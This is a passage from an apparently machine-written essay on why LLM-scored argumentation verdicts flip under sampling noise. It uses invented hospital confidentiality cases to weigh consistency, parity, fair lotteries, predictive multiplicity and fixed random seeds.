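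An alternative to resampling is to report the smallest change in the scores that would reverse the verdict. Kampik and colleagues describe a method for this in their work on strength change explanations. The user picks which base scores may change and the desired order of final strengths. An explanation is a set of new base scores that produces that order, and the best explanation has the smallest total change.

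To include a cut-off in this scheme, the designer adds a dummy argument with a base score of 0.5 and no links, so its final strength is always 0.5. Reversing a verdict then means changing whether the claim is stronger or weaker than the dummy argument.

In the transplant case, P1 has the steepest slope under DF-QuAD, so the smallest change that reverses the verdict is a change to P1 alone. The verdict flips when P1 falls from 0.90 to 0.875, a distance of 0.025. If the model answers in steps of five percentage points, lowering P1 by one step, to 0.85, is enough to flip the verdict.

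| Semantics | Current verdict | Smallest total change | Change per score if all four move against the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | permitted | 0.025, all in P1 | about 0.011 |
| Quadratic energy and Euler-based | not permitted | just over 0.05, in any of the scores | just over 0.0125 |

Measured by total change, the DF-QuAD verdict looks twice as fragile as the other two, but the difference nearly disappears if all four scores move at once. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the noise usually affects one score or several. Reports of the distance should also include the noise level. A change of 0.025 is less than one standard deviation if the scores' standard deviation is 0.04, but a very safe distance if it is 0.005.

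The result also depends on which scores are allowed to change. If the model also scored the claim and returned 0.50, lowering that score by about 0.005 would be enough to reverse the DF-QuAD verdict.

For four arguments, the distance is easy to calculate by hand. For larger graphs, Kampik and colleagues use a search that nudges each score, checks whether the order improves, and adjusts the scores accordingly. They tested it on random layered graphs with 59 to 104 arguments. The search found a solution in at least 99% of graphs when every score could change, but in at most 3% when only the first layer could change. It stops at the first solution it finds and does not try to keep the change small, so the true distance may be shorter than the one it returns.

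Sometimes no solution exists, as with a claim fixed at 0.8 under the Euler-based semantics. A system should report this, because objections, like noise, cannot change such a verdict.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) looks for changes in the weights of the links instead of the base scores, which suits systems like GRASP where the noise is in the attack scores. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) identifies the arguments responsible for a reversal that has already happened. For example, if a second run of the transplant case returns 0.85 for P1 and 0.74 for N2, with the other scores unchanged, DF-QuAD's verdict flips to "not permitted". The change in P1 is responsible, since the lower score for N2 favours disclosure.

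## Whether a verdict that flips can be principled

No remedy removes every flip, so a designer has to decide whether the rest are acceptable. One defence is that the system is principled because it applies a published rule to arguments that anyone can read. Whether it succeeds depends on what "principled" means and on why the verdict flipped.

Two cases help to compare the answers. In the transplant case, the arguments are almost evenly matched. In the other, the same patient tells the assistant that he has lost his religious faith. The argument for telling the transplant team without his consent is that the team could arrange emotional support (scored 0.45). The argument against is that he spoke in confidence and his beliefs have no bearing on the operation (scored 0.75). These scores are also invented.

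Suppose we use quadratic energy to decide both cases, and every score has a variance of 0.013, the level of wording noise that Freedman and colleagues measured. The average scores give "not permitted" in both cases. A fresh sample of scores gives "permitted" about 41% of the time in the transplant case and 3% of the time in the faith case.

### Three meanings of "principled"

People call a decision principled when it follows a general rule fixed in advance, when the decision-maker can trace it to stated reasons, or when like cases receive like decisions. A decision can be principled in some of these senses but not others. A hospital that never discloses anything a patient says follows a rule and treats like cases alike, but it gives no reasons specific to the case. A doctor who follows no rule but explains every decision carefully gives reasons, but may still treat like cases differently.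 A pipeline whose verdicts flip follows a rule and gives reasons, but it does not treat like cases alike, because it can reach different verdicts on exact copies of the same case.

The semantics and the cut-off never change, but the scores they are applied to come partly from chance, which weakens even the claim that the pipeline follows a fixed rule. The designer has fixed how verdicts are reached, but not which verdict each kind of case receives. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), Cooper, Frankle and De Sa argue that machine-learning code does not fit the familiar comparison of code with law because one program yields a distribution of outcomes.

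Tracing the verdict to reasons also explains it only partly. If the patient asks why the assistant told his team about the drinking, the hospital can show him the graph and the calculation. But the hospital cannot explain why P1 scored 0.97 that day and not 0.90, a difference that decides the verdict in a near tie.

Consistency alone is not much of an achievement, since a scorer that gives every argument 0.5 is consistent. A principled system might still need to be consistent.

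### The demand for consistency

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asks whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. He starts from the judgements of competent people about particular cases and looks for principles that would produce the same judgements. One of his seven conditions for counting a judgement as evidence is stability, which requires that competent judges have decided similar cases the same way at other times and places. Cases are similar when their relevant facts and competing interests are similar. If judges decide a kind of case one way one day and another way the next, none of those judgements qualifies. Rawls thinks it unreasonable to be confident in a judgement when competent people disagree about it.

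This passage concerns the evidence for principles, not the results of applying them, so it does not directly count against a verdict that flips. Rawls also excludes judgements reached by consciously applying ethical principles, so a verdict from a formal rule is not the kind of judgement he has in mind. The base scores are closer to it, because the scoring model does not derive them from a principle and the calculation relies on them much as Rawls's theory relies on considered judgements. By his standard, a score that changes from day to day is a poor basis for the calculation.

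The *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* also requires consistency of the principles themselves. Anyone who applies them intelligently should reach the same judgements as the competent judges in each case. However, Rawls asks for stability only "by and large", and he prefers evidence from cases that are not especially difficult. The faith case is not especially difficult, so a reversal there counts against the system. Competent people might well disagree about the transplant case, and Rawls would then exclude it from the evidence.

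The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related demand of governments, which he called integrity. It requires legislators and judges to treat the law as the expression of one coherent set of principles. He mainly objected to "checkerboard" laws, which settle a moral disagreement by dividing people arbitrarily. In one of his examples, abortion is a crime for women born in even years but not for women born in odd years. Such a law gives each side something and may even reflect the balance of public opinion, but Dworkin objected that the principles that would justify one half of it rule out the other half.

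A hospital whose assistant reveals drinking in 41% of identical cases produces a pattern similar to a checkerboard law, although nobody chose it. The hospital tells some patients that confidentiality prevails and others that medical need prevails, even though the reasons on each side are the same. The faith case is less like a checkerboard law, because legislators endorse both halves of such a law, whereas a hospital would reject a decision to reveal that a patient had lost his faith, much as an appeal court overturns a mistaken ruling.

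The strictest version of the demand does not depend on a theory of evidence or law. Two patients with the same illness might confess to the same drinking in the same words, and the assistant might tell one man's team but not the other's. To justify this, the hospital would have to point to a difference between the men that bears on disclosure. The men differ only in how the scores happened to come out, and luck in scoring does not bear on disclosure. Treating them differently is therefore unjustified, even if each decision has a respectable argument behind it.

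Comparative accounts of algorithmic fairness also all start from a commitment to treating like cases alike, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the same complaint about human professionals in *Noise* (2021), where "noise" means unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Variation among doctors and judges is therefore a weak excuse for inconsistency in a system whose selling point is a fixed rule.

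The argument still applies if no two patients are exactly alike, because a large hospital will see close matches, and each patient can also complain that his own result depended on luck. A defence of the verdict has to challenge the argument itself, either by claiming that the scores are imperfect measures of something that does bear on disclosure or by denying that every difference in outcome needs a justification.

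### Scores as imperfect measurements

Suppose a law forbids driving above a certain blood alcohol level. Two drivers with exactly the same level, close to the limit, may get breath-test readings on opposite sides of it. The law is still principled, because legislators fixed the limit in advance for a good reason and the instrument occasionally misreads a real quantity. On this view, a pipeline whose verdicts flip has a sound rule and an imperfect instrument. The two patients who confess in the same words should get the same verdict, and when they don't, one of the readings was wrong.

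The comparison holds only if the instrument measures something. Jacobs and Wallach, whom *Same Model, Different People* cites, treat fairness similarly. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they measure a stand-in and must check that it is reliable and valid. A reliable scorer gives the same argument the same number each time, and a valid one gives a number that reflects the argument's strength. Repeating the measurement can establish reliability, but establishing validity requires some idea of the argument's true strength.

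The simplest candidate for an argument's strength is its average score over many runs. That average exists, but it depends on the model as much as on the argument, and another model would have a different one. If averages define strength, then strength is relative to the model, and two models can disagree without either being in error.

The score could also be the probability that the argument is true. This suits arguments such as P1, because transplant surgeons could say whether a team cannot judge the risk of an operation without knowing about a patient's drinking. It suits N1 badly, because disclosure without consent would obviously break the patient's confidence. A score of 0.80 for N1 measures how much the broken confidence matters, not a 20% doubt that it would be broken.

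Misra and colleagues define a property that avoids both problems, which they call structural sufficiency. An argument has it if every argument that attacks it is also attacked by something in the graph. The definition considers only attacks in the graph, not objections that a critic might think of later, so sufficiency can be determined exactly once the links are known. However, it doesn't settle the transplant case. The claim that the assistant may disclose is not sufficient, because nothing attacks N1 or N2. The opposite claim is not sufficient either, because nothing attacks P1 or P2. Their graded version, GRASP, can compare arguments, but it needs attack scores from a language model, which reintroduces the noise.

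The most promising candidate for a correct score is the weight that competent judges would give an argument after careful thought. Rawls holds that moral knowledge is objective if there is a reasonable and reliable method for testing moral decisions, whether or not values exist as entities of their own. If well-informed people tended to agree on how much breaking a confidence matters, a score could be closer to or further from the weight they agreed on, and it would make sense to call a score far from that weight an error.

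People may, however, agree on the order of the arguments without agreeing on numbers. They might agree that P1 is the strongest argument, followed by N1, N2 and P2, and have no view on whether N1 deserves 0.80 or 0.70. Any set of numbers in that order would then represent their judgements equally well. Under quadratic energy, some of those sets give "permitted" in the transplant case and others give "not permitted", so if the arguments have only an order of strength, the case has no true verdict.

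The faith case does not have this problem. It has one argument on each side, so any scores that rank the two arguments in the same order give the same verdict. The measurement reply therefore works well there. On that reply, confidentiality outweighs the case for disclosure, and the 3% of runs that give a different verdict are mistakes.

The reply justifies the rule, but not the hospital's reliance on a single reading. If the errors are independent, averaging nine samples makes a flip in the faith case practically impossible. Similarly, if authorities knew that a breath test misread 3% of clear cases and that repeating it would correct nearly all of those errors, they would have no good excuse for prosecuting a driver on one reading.

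### Near ties and parity

If the transplant case has no true verdict, perhaps either answer is acceptable. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal either. The usual test is to improve one option slightly, which would make it the better one if the two had been exactly equal. Suppose that telling the transplant team would also save a nurse a ten-minute phone call. If disclosure and silence had been exactly equal, saving the call would make disclosure better. Most people would probably find it absurd to break a patient's confidence for that reason, and equally absurd to say that silence must have been slightly better all along.

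None of the gradual semantics can represent parity. They give every claim a final strength on a single scale, so the claim is above the cut-off, below it or exactly on it, and even the smallest improvement breaks a tie. For somebody who accepts parity, the difference between 0.505 under DF-QuAD and 0.499 under quadratic energy is therefore false precision. An abstention band comes closer to representing parity, because a small improvement usually leaves the claim inside the band.

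The reply from parity to the strict argument for consistency is that not every difference in outcome needs a justification. Someone who orders fish on Monday and pasta on Tuesday doesn't have to explain the change if both were reasonable choices. Likewise, if disclosing and staying silent are both reasonable, neither patient receives a decision that the reasons rule out.

However, this defence is weaker when the assistant has to say whether disclosure is permitted, because a tie then has a correct answer, which depends on where the burden of proof lies. If a tie means that disclosing and staying silent are both acceptable, disclosure is permitted, and every run that returns "not permitted" is wrong. If a hospital instead holds that only a clearly stronger case can override confidentiality, the correct answer to a tie is "not permitted". The defence works better when the system chooses between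 two actions, such as the slow and fast feeding speeds in the robot experiment of Civit and colleagues.

A 41% flip probability may mean that the reasons are on a par, but it is not enough to show this, because a poor scorer can produce the same figure in a case that a competent judge would find easy. One way to tell these apart is to score the arguments again with a better model, more samples or more facts about the patient. If the verdict then flips much less often, the flipping was mostly error, but if well-informed judges still disagree, parity becomes more plausible.

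Parity cannot justify a flipped verdict in the faith case, because one side is already clearly stronger. Adding the saved phone call to the case for disclosure would not change the verdict, and neither would adding ten.

### Fair lotteries and accidental ones

Chance has a respectable place in ethics. *Selecting people randomly* (Broome, 1984) considers when fairness requires a random choice among candidates for a good that not all of them can have. Rawls's principles of justice also allow random choice. If several people have equal claims that cannot all be satisfied, even partly, he recommends an "impartially arbitrary" method, such as drawing the highest card. The method is arbitrary because a high card has nothing to do with anybody's claim, and impartial because everyone has the same chance beforehand.

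A flipping verdict in a near tie differs from a lottery of this kind because the two patients who confess to drinking are not competing for anything. The hospital can keep both men's secrets or tell both men's teams. *Treating Broome Fairly* emphasises that, for Broome, equal claims call for equal treatment, which is perfectly fair even when everybody gets nothing. The hospital therefore meets this requirement if it treats the two men alike, whichever option it chooses. If it flips a coin for each of them, it can create an inequality it could easily have avoided.

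A lottery makes more sense for settling the conflict within a single case. The patient has a claim to confidentiality, other people on the waiting list have a claim to a well-informed allocation of livers, and the hospital must either disclose or not. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, explains that Broome favours a weighted lottery for competing claims to one indivisible good, with a stronger claim getting a better chance. The next table compares such a lottery with the odds that noise would produce under quadratic energy. It uses the total score on each side as the strength of that side's claims, which is a generous assumption because P1 is a medical point, not a person's claim.

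| Chance of "permitted" | Weighted lottery | Noise, standard deviation 0.04 | Noise, standard deviation 0.08 | Noise, standard deviation 0.114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant case | 49% | 27% | 38% | 41% |
| Faith case | 38% | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |

Unlike the weighted lottery's odds, which depend only on the claims, the odds from noise also depend on the quality of the scorer. Replacing the model would therefore change a patient's chances even if his case stayed the same. Nobody chose those odds or had to defend them, and they may not be impartial. If the scorer tends to rate arguments lower when a patient writes in dialect, two patients with equal claims face different odds, whereas a card draw would give them the same odds.

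The lottery also seems to give the wrong result in the faith case. Few people would accept a 38% chance that the assistant reveals a man's loss of faith because the team might offer him emotional support. Broome's theory is compatible with this reaction. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five without tossing it because the greater good outweighs fairness. Similarly, when the reasons are as unequal as in the faith case, the hospital should act on the stronger ones without a lottery.

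A fair lottery is also public, which sampling noise is not, but disclosure could partly fix this. A hospital could tell patients that the assistant's verdict depends on chance in close cases and publish the flip probability, so that they could decide what to confide. The odds would still be accidental unless the hospital detected near ties and settled them with a separate draw, at odds it had chosen and could defend.

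Even a well-run draw might be the wrong way to decide whether to keep a secret. People accept lotteries for scarce school places because nobody has a better claim than anybody else. But a patient who confides in a hospital has reason to expect that somebody will judge whether to disclose what he said. If the hospital cannot judge, it can ask an ethics committee or keep quiet by default, and either would respect that expectation better than a draw.

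### When an arbitrary decision wrongs somebody

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in systems that predict how people will behave. Equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple models to predict whether people would reoffend, each on a different random sample of a widely used dataset called COMPAS. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend. They split evenly over another, so the prediction for that person depended on which model the authorities deployed.

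Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. A value of 1 means they always agree. With two possible answers and many models, the minimum is about 0.5, which means the models split evenly. When they used a more flexible kind of model on the same records, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. The models nevertheless had similar average error rates for different racial groups, so checking only those averages would not have revealed that the models were almost evenly split on many people.

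Self-consistency, the probability that two runs of the assistant agree, is about 0.52 in the transplant case and 0.94 in the faith case. Cooper and colleagues propose a system that abstains when self-consistency falls below a chosen level, and they use 0.75 in their examples. At that level, the assistant would abstain in the transplant case and decide the faith case.

Cooper and colleagues interpret low self-consistency differently from the parity defence. When the models split evenly over a person, they conclude that the training process is not confident enough to justify either decision, whereas parity would make both acceptable. This is partly because a person either will or will not reoffend, so one of the predictions is wrong. In an experiment on census data about income, the average error rate was close to 40% for the cases on which their system abstained and 8% for those it decided,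 so the unstable predictions were also less accurate. It is harder to establish whether unstable moral verdicts are inaccurate too, because there is no later event to check them against.

There is a serious case that one isolated arbitrary decision in hiring or lending does not wrong anyone unless something else is also amiss, such as discrimination or a broken promise. On this view, an employer who picks candidates by a silly criterion, such as the colour of their shoelaces, mainly harms the business, and applicants have no general right that an employer pursue its own interests efficiently. Rejecting somebody because of race is wrong, but it would be just as wrong if race were a useful predictor, so arbitrariness is not what makes it wrong.

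The argument is persuasive for shoelaces, but it helps the hospital very little. A hospital promises confidentiality, and patients rely on that promise when they decide what to reveal. When the assistant discloses the patient's loss of faith, it breaks the promise without an adequate reason. This wrongs him, and it would wrong him equally if the assistant disclosed it on every run. In the transplant case, the promise has exceptions, and the dispute is about whether this is one of them. The patient objects that an exception should depend on reasons, and that here it depended on luck.

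Noise can also cause discrimination. Cooper and colleagues found that predictions in the income data were noticeably less consistent for men than for women, although such differences between groups were rare in their experiments. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) examines arbitrary hiring decisions under Canadian anti-discrimination law and notes that lawyers have said little about them. If an assistant's scores were steady for patients who are native speakers and erratic for other patients, the second group could object to the difference in reliability even if both groups had the same share of disclosures.

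If many employers use the same screening program, all of them may reject an applicant it misjudges. With some randomness in the program, different employers reject different people, and an applicant needs only one employer to say yes. Some critics of automated hiring therefore recommend adding randomness on purpose.

Randomness has the opposite effect for a patient with a secret, because he needs the assistant to keep it every time. Suppose the assistant reconsiders the faith case ten times, with freshly worded arguments each time. At a 3% flip probability, it has roughly a one in four chance of disclosing the secret at least once. In the transplant case, the chance exceeds 99%. A system that decides once and keeps its decision avoids this accumulated risk.

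A human reviewer may also catch a bad verdict before anyone acts on it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) distinguishes arbitrariness in a model from arbitrariness in the final decision, and notes that researchers have had little evidence on how often the first leads to the second. A doctor would probably stop the disclosure in the faith case. In the transplant case, a doctor with no firm view might defer to whichever verdict she was shown.

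### Fixing the random seed

The simplest technical way to stop a verdict from flipping is to fix the random seed, the starting value from which the software computes the random numbers it uses to sample a language model's words. With the same seed and the same input, the model produces the same words, barring rounding differences. The two patients who confess in identical words would then receive identical verdicts, as the strict argument for consistency requires.

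But the verdict still depends on the choice of seed, which has nothing to do with disclosure. If all the noise in the transplant case were run noise, about 41% of seeds would give "permitted" and the rest "not permitted". *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes how a developer can build arbitrariness into a model with the equivalent of a coin flip at the design stage. A developer who fixes the seed does the same, making the arbitrary choice once at setup instead of leaving the verdict to chance each time a patient confesses.

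The consistency that a fixed seed provides does not extend far beyond exact copies. If one patient writes "I've started drinking again" and another writes "I have been drinking again", the model may score them differently even with the same seed. A fixed seed affects only run noise, and the variance assumed for the two cases came from rewording. A principle that treated like cases alike only when their wording was identical would not satisfy Rawls, who compares cases by their relevant facts and interests.

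Fixing the seed can also hide the instability. An auditor who ran the transplant case 20 times would see 20 identical verdicts and might conclude that the case was clear-cut. Cooper and colleagues make the same criticism of evaluations that examine a single trained model, because they conceal how differently other models from the same training process would have treated the same person. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) asks whether a procedure that seems to settle disagreement between models resolves it or only hides it. A hospital that fixes the seed can avoid misleading anyone by testing many other seeds and publishing how often they change the verdict.

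A fixed seed also weakens the comparison with a lottery. Spiekermann argues that the losers of an ordinary lottery, unlike those of many other uncertain processes, can truthfully be told that the result could easily have gone the other way and they could have won. A patient whose scores came from a fresh draw can be told the same. Once the developer has fixed the seed, this is no longer true in the same sense, because the outcome for the patient's exact words was settled before he typed them, even though he could not predict it.

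There are still good reasons to fix the seed. It lets a patient who appeals reproduce the calculation, and it stops an employee from rerunning the system until it gives the answer she wants. The second benefit disappears if someone can pick the seed after seeing the case, so the hospital would have to commit to one in advance. In the faith case, an unlucky seed would make the system reveal the secret of every patient who used those words, but it would also let a tester reproduce the error and correct it. In the transplant case, no seed is correct, so a tester who found that a different seed reversed the verdict would have no reason to prefer either seed.
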